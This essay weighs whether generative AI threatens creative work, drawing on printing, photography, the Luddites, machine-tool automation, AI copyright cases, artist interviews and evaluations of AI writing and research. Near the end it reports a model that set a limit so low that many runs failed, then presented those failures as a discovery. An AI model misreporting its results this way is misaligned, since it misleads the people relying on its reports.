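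Some of de Strata's complaints were fair. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* notes that many early printed classics were full of errors, and that a very bad edition of Ovid drove out a better one because it had appeared first. De Strata also argued that students absorb a text only by copying it out, according to Delloso (2015), *Litre de stampa son caliginose*, a thesis based partly on three previously unknown texts in de Strata's own hand. This closely resembles the modern argument that designers learn from the difficulty of doing the work themselves.

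The Doge ignored him. Printing was far faster than copying. One contemporary boasted that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could previously copy in a year, which would make each printer about sixty times as productive as a scribe. The saving in money was smaller, since printers had to pay for type and a lot of paper. Kostylo (2008) estimates in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* that a printed book cost a quarter or a fifth as much to produce as a handwritten one.

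That was enough to shrink the scribes' trade quickly. History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* gives the scholar Paul Needham's counts of surviving dated European manuscripts. They fall from 1,035 for 1466–70 to 531 for 1476–80 and 309 for 1486–90, a drop of 70 per cent in twenty years. Scribes didn't always date their work, so the counts are only a sample, but the timing closely matches the growth of printing. Many scribes went to work in printing shops, and by the sixteenth century people copied only large choir books and fine presentation copies by hand, according to Smarthistory's *Making books for profit in medieval times*. Work for illuminators and rubricators, who added decoration and red lettering, rose for a time because there were more books to decorate, according to *The Art of Reading*.

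De Strata's situation was different from that of writers today, though his complaints sound modern. Printing took work from people who copied texts and made it easier for people who composed them to reach readers. De Strata translated and abridged saints' lives as well as copying them, so the press threatened one part of his work and could have helped the other. A novelist who fears generative AI is in a worse position, because AI can also compose the text. De Strata's case is good evidence that moral panic about cheap, badly made culture is an old habit, but weak evidence about what happens when a machine does the writing.

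### Baudelaire against the camera

Photography is a better comparison, because a camera makes originals. In 1859 the organisers of the Salon, the official art exhibition in Paris, let photographers show their work in the same building, though in a separate display. In his review of that year's Salon, the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography a refuge for painters who lacked the talent or energy to finish their studies, and he thought a public that wanted exact copies of nature had made a god of it.

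Baudelaire accepted photography as a humble assistant that could fill tourists' albums, help astronomers and record crumbling buildings, just as printing and shorthand had served literature without creating any. He did not want it to intrude on the imaginary, or on anything whose value depends on "the addition of something of a man's soul". More accurate cameras would not have satisfied him, because his objection was one of principle, about expression.

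Photography first hurt the painters of miniature portraits, which people carried and gave as gifts much as they later did with photographs. *The English Miniature* (Quennell, 1982) reports that over two hundred miniatures by some thirty artists hung in the Royal Academy's exhibition in the first year of Queen Victoria's reign. By the late 1850s miniatures were rare there, according to Anthony Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*, and many miniaturists made their living by tinting photographs. A London museum tried to revive the art with a major exhibition in 1863, but failed. A society of miniature painters founded in 1896 did better and still holds annual exhibitions, but miniatures are now a specialist interest. *Pictorialism and Late Victorian Photography* counts a handful of photographers in the mid-1840s, 66 in 1855 and 147 in 1857. They sold portraits to families who could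 never have paid a painter.

With photography, a machine took over the making of originals. One branch of a creative trade collapsed within about twenty years, and a new creative trade grew up beside it. Photography eventually became an art, which Baudelaire didn't expect. Defenders of the mechanisation view can fairly cite it as a precedent for generative AI.

The comparison with photography has limits, though. Every new photographic portrait needed a photographer, so the technology created jobs as it spread, and miniaturists who lost their trade could find work colouring the prints. A camera can also record only what is in front of it, so painters lost portrait work but kept subjects that couldn't be photographed, such as saints, dragons and battles nobody had seen. Baudelaire would have left the recording of what exists to photography if painters could keep the imaginary. That division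 no longer holds, because an image generator can make a dragon as easily as a portrait.

### Whether the losers always lose

Transformer uses de Strata and the Luddites to predict that the backlash against AI will be noisy and will fail. It argues that the people who gain from a new technology usually far outnumber those who lose by it, and gain enough to ignore the losers' complaints. Most people in the 1810s did not work in skilled textile trades, and the machines gave them cheaper clothes. Textiles employed as many as a million people at the time, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. AI that does legal work will likewise upset law students, while most people will pay lower legal fees.

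Transformer also argues that complaints come from the people best able to make themselves heard, who may not be the ones losing most. Many graduates who now object to AI barely cared about supermarket self-checkouts or automated production lines. This rival explanation of the backlash is fairly persuasive. If it is correct, automation gets more attention when it reaches writers and lawyers because they are good at getting noticed, and how repetitive the work is has little to do with it.

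But it isn't clear that the Luddites lost because they were outnumbered. In a *Scientific American* interview, *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, the journalist Brian Merchant says that crowds cheered them in the streets, that they won higher wages and better conditions for about six months, and that unions were illegal. Twelve thousand soldiers and the threat of hanging seem to explain the defeat at least as well as the number of people who gained from cheaper cloth. Small groups with a lot at stake can beat much larger ones when they are free to organise, as American musicians did in the 1940s when they won payments by refusing to record.

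The examples are also all technologies that succeeded, which is why people still tell stories about printing and power looms. Public opposition has helped to keep genetically modified crops off most European farms, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, so a list that included such cases would look less one-sided. Even if every backlash had failed, that would not show that the objections were unfounded, and the croppers had good reason to object whether or not they could win.

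Transformer also concedes that the artists, lawyers, doctors and accountants whom AI now threatens make up a larger share of the population than ever before, and belong to the class with the most influence over politics and the media. Few Luddites could vote. Transformer adds that the disruption could be worse than the industrial revolution, and that the gap between losing old jobs and gaining new ones might be "unbridgeable". These concessions leave only the claim that winners outnumber losers to support its forecast, and that could also fail if AI threatens the jobs of the people who are supposed to benefit from lower prices.

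A reader who commented below the article disputed the comparison, arguing that earlier machines extended what people could think or make and left their thinking skills in demand. A scribe who lost work to the printing press could still reason and write. In the reader's view, AI takes over analysis, synthesis and the use of language, the skills that displaced workers could fall back on, and the kinds of new industries that once absorbed them may also be open to automation. The reader added that a panic can resemble an earlier false alarm and still be justified.

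Prony's logarithms show that this reply overstates the history. Arithmetic is a thinking skill, and machines took it over. Until the mid-twentieth century "computer" usually meant a person, and observatories and insurance offices employed many of them. According to Daston, calculating machines may at first have increased the number of people doing this work, and for about a century the work stayed as tedious as before. The job eventually disappeared, and today hardly anyone considers doing sums intellectual work. Something similar could happen to competent everyday prose.

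The reply is stronger as a point about breadth. Clerks who lost work to calculating machines could move into jobs that required writing, judgment or dealing with people, because the machines only did sums. A model that drafts contracts, writes programs and paints book jackets leaves fewer jobs to move into, and it may spread to all of those within a few years. None of the earlier trades faced that. A cropper's son could become a clerk, and a miniaturist could tint photographs, but we can infer little from their experience about a machine that might learn the next job as quickly as they could.

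## The case that ownership and consent matter more than the kind of work

Some critics of generative AI care more about who controls the machine and who gets paid than about whether art is repetitive work or whether stocking makers had as much skill as illustrators. In their view, a knitter in 1811 and an illustrator today can both complain that somebody else brought in the machine on his own terms and kept most of what it earned. The illustrator can also complain that companies built the machine from illustrators' own pictures.

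### Bargaining by riot

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm supplied much of the historical support for this view in "The Machine Breakers" (1952). He described much machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", and rejected the idea that it was a blind panic about progress. Workers scattered across villages, with no lasting union, found it hard to hold a strike together. Breaking a machine stopped production even if some of them wanted to keep working, and prevented the employer from bringing in outsiders to run it. Miners in the north-east of England burned pithead machinery during eighteenth-century disputes, though they did not object to machines for raising coal.

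Hobsbawm treated attacks on labour-saving machines separately, but he thought those attackers were often selective too. Around 1780, rioters in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Both sizes did the same work, but a family could keep a small jenny at home, while a large one belonged to an employer.

Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) extends the argument to the present by comparing the factory owners of the 1810s with companies such as Amazon and Uber. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), an essay from the American think tank Brookings, borrows Merchant's idea that the Luddites were fighting "the enclosure of their future". It criticises academics for treating technology as something that "happens to" firms and workers, when owners choose how to use it. It also calls for rules on where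 AI systems may replace creative workers, which most proposed AI laws omit.

This history fits some Luddites better than others. The Nottinghamshire knitters objected to how employers used the frames, so an employer could have met their demands and kept his machines. The Yorkshire croppers faced a machine that did their job with far fewer people. They could have bargained over how fast employers introduced it and who shared the savings, but even with a fair wage for working the shearing frame, most of them would still have been left without work.

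### The machinist's tape

The American historian David Noble argued that employers choose between machines partly to gain control over workers. His *Forces of Production* (1984) is a history of automatic machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to shape. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate these tools.

One method of automating machine tools was record-playback, which General Electric and other firms developed in the late 1940s. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the tool's movements on magnetic tape. When someone played the tape back, the tool repeated the movements and cut another part like the first. The other method was numerical control. Programmers turned the shape in the engineering drawing into numbers and punched the instructions onto tape, so nobody had to make a part by hand first.

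Both methods automated the repetition, but with record-playback the firm still needed a machinist whenever it wanted a new part, and his knowledge stayed on the shop floor. Numerical control moved the planning of each cut to an office. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control largely for that reason, even in shops where record-playback would have been cheaper and simpler. He also found that firms with numerical control still relied on experienced machinists to correct faulty tapes and stop the tool before it ruined an expensive piece of metal.

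Managers had engineering reasons too. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the development of numerical control, wanted aircraft parts with curves that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, so there was no good performance to record. A recording also kept the machinist's hesitations, and changing the part could require a new recording. Noble replied that most metalworking shops didn't make parts like that. He showed that control was one of the managers' motives, but it is harder to show that they would have chosen differently without that motive.

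Training a model on artists' work resembles record-playback in that the skill comes from people who already do the job. But the machinist knew about the recording and was paid for the day, while most artists learned that their work had been used only after the image generators came out. Developers also collected finished pictures instead of recording how artists made them, so they were more like a rival who buys a machined part and works out how to make it.

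The tape and the model also differ in what they can make. A tape could produce only the part that the machinist had cut, so the firm had to call him back for the next one and he could ask for more money. A model can produce pictures that nobody drew, so an illustrator whose work went into it doesn't have the same bargaining power. Removing one person's pictures from a collection of millions would also hardly change what the model produces.

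With generative AI, the developer decides what the model will do and what it costs, and the customer types the request, so the illustrator has no part in either. Generative AI takes its skill from workers, as record-playback did, and removes control from them, as numerical control did. Noble's history supports the ownership view because it shows that firms could have automated the same work in a different way. Developers could likewise have begun with licensed pictures and pictures old enough to be out of copyright. But there is less sign that they avoided this in order to weaken artists. Scraping the web was quick and cheap, and the early models would probably have been worse without it.

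Consent might not have protected the machinist's job either. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked in General Electric's publicity department at the time, based a scene in his novel *Player Piano* (1952) on record-playback. Engineers choose a machinist named Rudy Hertz, who is proud to be picked, and record him at his lathe. The tape then makes machinists like him unnecessary.

### What the law has required so far

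In the United States, a company may copy protected work without permission if the copying counts as fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company took and the effect on the market for the original. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), AI companies say that training transforms the material into something new, while copyright owners reply that the companies use the material to generate competing work.

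In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup held that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had made fair use of books by training on them, but not by keeping a library of pirated copies. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors in that case had not proved that Meta's model harmed their sales. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model, unlike a pupil, can produce endless competing books for anyone who asks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both judges ruled on the particular uses and evidence before them, so later cases depend on their own facts.

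Anthropic settled the claims over piracy for $1.5 billion, the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) says the pirated books were used to train Claude. But Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that none of its commercially released models trained on the two pirate collections covered by the settlement. Anthropic must destroy its files from those collections. Authors gave up claims only over what Anthropic acquired and copied up to 25 August 2025, and they can still sue over what its models produce. The agreement also leaves in place Alsup's ruling that training was fair use, though that ruling doesn't bind other courts, according to Silicon Canals (2026).

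The settlement is therefore a poor example of artists getting paid for training. An author whose books Anthropic only bought and scanned has no claim under it. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) also reports that rightsholders filed claims on 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works, and that each work should bring in about $3,127 after lawyers' fees and costs. If the publishing contract is still in force, the publisher takes half by default, leaving the author about $1,560. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive roughly $21 million. Books that weren't registered with the Copyright Office in time got nothing, and one author lost the payout on three books because her publisher had failed to register them. By early September, law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of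 the payments.

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training considered work that few people would call art. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question taken from Westlaw's headnotes and several passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant.

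Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against it on 29 September 2026, finding that it had used 2,243 headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw, to help people find the law. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free-to-use court opinions, but it took the headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. That principle would be a problem for companies that scraped pictures because it was convenient.

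But Ross's system only retrieved existing text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect parties in pending suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) is more confident that the ruling matters for generative AI, but it was written for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rights holders. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work. In Germany, however, a collecting society won a case against OpenAI in a Munich court in November 2025 over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word, and it won another against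 the music generator Suno in July 2026.

The Ross case supports the ownership view in one respect, because Westlaw's claim succeeded even though headnotes are brief, mostly factual and written to house rules. A group of programmers made a similar complaint in November 2022, when they sued Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, alleging that a coding assistant reproduced their code without the credit that the code's licences required. The argument from expression doesn't cover cases like these, but people who ask only about permission and payment can treat a headnote, a program and a painting alike.

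### What consent would and wouldn't change

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Eight of the fifteen had never used it. The researchers had asked for artists with positive or negative attitudes, but mostly critics came forward, so we can't infer from these numbers what queer artists in general think.

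Several of the artists called training on their work theft. One digital fan artist thought a model trained with consent was more ethical, and explained this with a rule that fan artists already had. They condemn tracing, which is copying another person's drawing without asking, but accept drawing over a "base", a template that its maker offers for others to draw on. Both involve copying lines, so the rule depends on what the original artist agreed to. It is older than image generators, so it can't have been invented as an excuse to oppose them.

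Another artist said that consent would make the technology feel "a lot more ethical" but still worried that people would use the resulting model to make pornographic or degrading pictures. A third didn't believe that companies would respect an opt-out and had stopped putting work online, so a distrusted company's offer to ask for consent would have made no difference to them.

Other objections had nothing to do with training data. Five of the fifteen spoke of art having or lacking a "soul". Some objected to people passing off generated pictures as drawn ones, and one compared this with machine embroidery, which she accepted because its makers don't pretend to have sewn it by hand. Some were afraid that managers would fire artists or give them two days to do a week's work. Permission from the artists whose work was used for training would not remove that fear. Many thought private use was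 more acceptable than use for profit, and one said that if artists didn't need to live off their art, nobody would be having this conversation. These last complaints fit the ownership view, but they concern who benefits from the machine rather than who agreed to its construction.

### Artists defending their position

*Artisanal Intelligence* (Clarissou, 2023) criticizes artists who rely on copyright from a Marxist position. Clarissou agrees that companies will use AI to push down pay, but thinks the loudest artists argue as artisans, meaning small producers who own their tools and sell what they make. Most people in film, animation and video games are employees who seldom own the copyright in what they draw at work, so stronger copyright would give their employers more power. In 2023 a campaign to protect human artists was raising money to lobby alongside the Copyright Alliance, whose members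 include Disney, Netflix and Getty.

This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the consent argument. If a studio owns ten years of an animator's drawings, it can legally license them to an AI company or train its own model on them, and the animator may lose her job to the resulting model. The publishers' half of the Anthropic money is a milder example of the same problem.

Clarissou also denies that training is like enclosure, the fencing off of common land that drove English villagers out. Villagers could no longer use the land, whereas a picture used for training is still there for everyone to see. But artists who complain of theft usually mean that they have lost commissions, or a say in how people use their work, and they can lose both while keeping every picture. Clarissou argues that we should use unions and collective ownership of the machines to build a world in which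 being copied doesn't cost people their income. That may be right as a long-term aim, but artists who need to pay rent this year already have copyright and don't yet have collective ownership.

A more hostile critic would say that the moral language mainly protects professional status. Someone who has spent fifteen years learning to draw loses standing when a stranger can produce a similar picture in a minute, and accusing the stranger of theft or soullessness is one way to keep him out of the profession. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes how occupations compete for control over kinds of work, and nothing suggests that artists are exempt. Clarissou noticed that before image generators, artists insisted that drawing was a hard-won skill that deserved a professional's pay, but afterwards many told people who used AI that anyone could pick up a pencil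 and that even a bad drawing had more soul.

The interviews suggest that this is not a full explanation. Only one of the fifteen artists mainly lived off art, and several gave most of their work away, so they had little professional standing to defend. They could still have been defending their standing among other fans, and they described people scrutinising the hands in pictures and wrongly accusing artists of using AI. But the rule against tracing suggests that they also cared about permission.

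Some of the people who want payment also seem to use the tools. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) compare two figures in *Dream Machine*. In an Adobe survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries, 86 per cent used generative AI. In a British government consultation, 88 per cent of roughly ten thousand responses through its online portal wanted AI companies to license work in every case, and 3 per cent backed the government's plan to let companies train unless owners opted out. Woodbridge, whose own studio uses AI tools in production, insists that both figures are true. Adobe sells such tools, and people who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so neither group is a fair sample. But an artist can use the software and still want its makers to pay, much as the knitters worked their frames while disputing the terms.

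Even if status motivates some artists, that wouldn't make them wrong, because whether a company had permission to use a picture doesn't depend on the artist's motives.

### A model that everyone agreed to

Illustrators' objections to image generators are probably not only about ownership and consent. Suppose a company trained a generator only on paintings by people who died before 1900. Nobody could call the training theft, but the generator could still take commissions from illustrators, most of whom would presumably still mind.

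Adobe trained its Firefly image generator, released in 2023, on its own stock library and on work out of copyright, and presented this as the responsible approach. Some photographers and illustrators who had sold pictures through the library still complained, because they had accepted its terms before image generators existed and nobody had asked them about this use. An artist who refuses to use Firefly may therefore still be objecting about consent. We could learn more from artists' refusals to use a model whose contributors had all knowingly agreed and been free to say no.

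The broader claim, that the dispute is about who controls the machine and who gets the proceeds, can explain why people would refuse the model trained on dead painters. Its owner would collect money that used to go to living illustrators. The claim also implies that if illustrators jointly owned a generator, decided which jobs it did and divided the income, their complaint about displacement should mostly disappear, even though the pictures would be no better.

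That arrangement wouldn't satisfy people who object to reading words that no one meant. Viewers who disliked Google's advertisement about a father using a chatbot for his daughter's fan letter were not complaining about who had supplied the training data. If a cooperative of writers had owned the chatbot, the girl still wouldn't have written the letter, and the text would have been much the same.

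## Whether creative work is non-repetitive, and whether that protects it

Illustrators would have little reason to argue over who owns an image generator if it couldn't do their work. Twenty years ago, most economists would have said that no machine could, because they thought creative work doesn't follow rules that anyone can write down. Their reasoning was close to the popular argument.

### Why economists thought creative work was safe

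When Autor and colleagues defined routine tasks in 2003, they classed creativity as non-routine, along with flexible problem-solving and persuasion. Computers had already taken over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, but creative tasks did "not (yet) lend themselves to computerization".

They took their explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. A programmer can only instruct a computer to do what somebody can spell out, so a skill that nobody can explain stays with the people who have it. One of Polanyi's examples was poetry. A reader can learn something from a poem without knowing the rules of rhyme and metre, and couldn't learn the same thing from the rules alone.

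Autor and colleagues also thought that computers would make this kind of work more valuable. Their model has a simple equation. Let R be the routine work that people do, C the routine work that computers do, N the non-routine work, and β a number between 0 and 1 for how much the non-routine part matters. Output is then

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β.

Routine work (R) and computers (C) are added together in the model, so a computer can replace a clerk. Non-routine work (N) is a separate term with no such substitute, and it is worth more when there is more routine work to go with it. Suppose β is ½ and there are 100 units of each kind of work. One more unit of non-routine work then adds about 0.5 to output. If computers raise the routine total to 400, the same extra unit adds about 1. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the theory well. From the 1970s people did less routine work and more non-routine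 work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest.

This protection holds only if nothing can substitute for N. If AI can also do non-routine work, and its contribution is A, the last term becomes (N + A)^β. With 100 units of routine work, 100 units of human non-routine work and 300 from AI, one more human unit adds only about 0.25, so the theory predicts a loss for creative workers instead of a gain.

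In a footnote, Autor and colleagues mentioned a possible exception: neural networks, software that recognises patterns instead of following written rules. They added that such technologies had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

### The 2013 forecast

In 2012 a Google program learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos, although nobody had told it what a cat was. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, recall the program in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. In 2013 they set out to estimate how many American jobs software like it could put at risk.

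With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read official descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one automatable or not. They then chose nine measures from the US government's occupational database to represent three things they expected to be hard to automate: creativity, social intelligence, and handling objects in untidy surroundings. The measures of creativity were originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Using the 70 labelled occupations, they fitted a statistical model relating the nine measures to the labels, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent made up 47 per cent of American employment.

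Frey and Osborne rated creative jobs among the least likely to be automated. They gave writers and authors a probability of about 4 per cent, and also put art directors, architects, journalists and software engineers at low risk. Technical writers, who produce documents such as instruction manuals, had a probability of 89 per cent. Fashion models were also at high risk, and Frey and Osborne later pointed out that companies were generating digital models within a few years.

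The method was very unlikely to find that novelists were at risk of automation, because the researchers who labeled the first 70 jobs already believed that creativity was hard for machines, and the statistical model extrapolated from their labels to the other 632. Frey and Osborne did say that the forecast held only "in the absence of major leaps".

In 2023 they partly conceded that they had underestimated the technology. They now counted creative tasks that recombine existing ideas as automatable. But they thought AI was better suited to sequels than to new stories. They expected it to manage another Batman plot, probably a dull one, but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. They also doubted that any prompt would have led to *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an art exhibition in 1917.

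Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, gave two reasons for these limits. The first is that AI does well when it has a clear goal, but someone making something truly new has no such goal. As they put it, "for what should you optimise?" The second is that developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so the models drift towards ordinary writing, or "average output". They thought AI would have to learn from small collections of expert work to avoid this, and they didn't expect that soon. They also suspected, wrongly, that the models of 2023 were already close to the limit of what the approach could do.

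### A thousand pairs of boots

Programmers who need explicit rules can't automate a skill that people can't explain, a problem known as Polanyi's paradox, but those people's work still provides examples of the skill. An online shop might have 1,000 descriptions of walking boots, each about eighty words long. No two are the same, and the copywriters couldn't say exactly what makes one good.

A model learns from the descriptions by guessing hidden words and correcting itself. It first picks up which words go together, so that "waterproof" makes "lining" more likely. After many corrections it picks up larger habits. Perhaps the descriptions open with the kind of walk the boot suits, and mention weight only when the boot is light. Nobody has to tell the model about that last habit, and the copywriters may not know they have it. When the shop supplies the details of boot 1,001, the details are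 new but the habits still apply, and the model writes a description that copies none of the others. (A real shop would start with a model that had already learned English from a vast amount of text, so its own examples would only need to teach the house style.)

A generative AI model doesn't have to work the way a copywriter does to take over part of the job. Autor and colleagues made the same point about cash machines, which took over much of the bank teller's job without being able to check a signature or make conversation.

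A thousand boot descriptions come to 80,000 words, about as many as a novel, but they are a thousand attempts at one task, while the novel is a single attempt. A novel's sentences resemble those in other novels, so a model has plenty of examples of how two sisters quarrel. It has far fewer examples of whatever is peculiar to a particular novel, such as a narrator whose lies the reader sees through only in chapter nineteen, and making that work depends on all eighteen chapters before it. It also takes much longer to judge whether a novel works than to compare a description with the boot, which the shop can do in a minute.

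Most illustrations are more like the boots. An illustrator may never draw the same fox twice, but foxes, side views and low evening light recur across millions of pictures, and an image generator can make a new fox from those parts alone.

### How much paid creative work is a variation

Nobody seems to have measured what share of paid creative work resembles the boots, but freelance commissions give some idea. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, together with the original briefs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some of the briefs. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon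 advertisement for a tree-care company to go with a recorded voice-over. Each job was a new variation on something that already existed.

Larger commissions often look repetitive too. Nine of the ten highest-grossing films in American cinemas in 2024 were sequels or prequels, and the tenth, *Wicked*, adapted a stage musical. The romance publisher Harlequin gives authors a target length for each series and expects a happy ending. If AI is best at sequels, as Frey and Osborne thought, it is good at much of what the creative industries sell.

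Mazeika and colleagues then gave the briefs to six AI agents, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results as readily as the professional's work. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Most of the successes were creative projects, including logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game. In new results that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects. It had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent criticised its drafts.

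Most commissions were therefore still beyond AI, and the evaluators would have rejected Fable 5's versions of both the ring and the advertisement. But the 2013 forecast was a poor guide to what AI could and couldn't do. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician and has a more or less correct answer. The success rate may also overstate AI's ability somewhat, because freelance projects leave out work that depends on a team or on talking to the client.

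### Hiding who wrote it

The evaluators of the freelance projects had the professional's version as a reference. Blind comparisons, in which judges don't know which piece the AI made, are a better test of whether AI work is merely average.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini followed the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the imitated author's style. No writer judged their own work.

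The experts chose the human passages 82.7 per cent of the time, according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). General readers chose the AI passage for its quality in 50 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of thirty authors by training it further on that author's complete works. After this, the experts preferred the AI passages 62 per cent of the time, and general readers had about a 70 per cent chance of choosing them for quality. The AI passages won more than half their comparisons on quality for 28 of the thirty authors. Fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 per cent of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript that long, though somebody would still have to turn the raw text into a book.

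Frey and Osborne thought that learning from small expert collections would take a breakthrough. But one author's collected works is such a collection, and a commercial fine-tuning service was enough to learn from it. This weakens the claim that AI writing has to be average.

The test did favour the machines, though. It asked for variations on a theme, such as imitations of Han Kang, and people who had spent years developing their own style had to write in somebody else's. The pieces were also only 450 words long, so they didn't have to stay coherent over nineteen chapters. Chakrabarty and colleagues said in 2025 that models couldn't yet keep a long story coherent without help, but expected that to change.

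It also matters who is judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reanalyzes five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to try to explain why such comparisons keep producing different results. Readers fell into two groups. Most non-experts cared about how easily a story read, while most experts cared about how its themes developed and how varied its language was. An AI story could please the first group and bore the second without either being wrong.

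Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers, some of whom had learned that they had preferred a machine's prose. Many lost confidence in their own taste and began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of its quality. They had objected to machine writing because of how well it performed, and when it improved they began to object on principle.

### Whether it all sounds the same

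Even good AI writing might be a problem if it is all alike. The same experiment provides some indirect evidence on this. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97 per cent of the passages that models wrote from instructions alone, and never mistook a human passage for a machine's. It could hardly have done that unless the AI passages had some features in common. One was the frequent use of clichés, which was part of the reason the expert readers disliked them. After the models were fine-tuned, Pangram identified only 3 per cent of their passages.

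People's writing also becomes more alike when they use AI. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with, but those stories resembled one another more. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write with and without AI suggestions, and found that the suggestions pushed Indian participants towards American ways of writing, for example by tending to offer pizza as a favourite food.

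Each writer in the first experiment had good reason to take the idea, but the collection as a whole got duller. A factory does something similar when it replaces many slightly different handmade bowls with copies of one good bowl. Fine-tuning makes this less of a worry, because a publisher could buy fifty distinct voices for a few thousand dollars. But all fifty would belong to existing authors, and somebody would still have to invent any new voice.

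It is less clear whether AI output is getting more uniform over time. Frey and Osborne expected the web to fill with poor AI text, making it worse for training. Models have still improved a great deal since then, but a model can become more capable without its output becoming more varied.

### Writing code and doing research

Programming doesn't repeat in its specifics either, but it suits machines better than fiction does because its results are easier to check. According to RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025), code either works or it doesn't, so people can judge a coding tool's output more reliably than a chatbot's prose. That is a little overstated, since working code can still be badly designed, but a model gets immediate feedback when its program crashes.

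Research is harder to judge. In autumn 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on eleven tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in.

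The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a discovery about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still crammed too much into a graphic, while the human designer made a simple chart. This weakens the boots example, because having examples wasn't enough. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

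In November Epoch reported on six models again, this time including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

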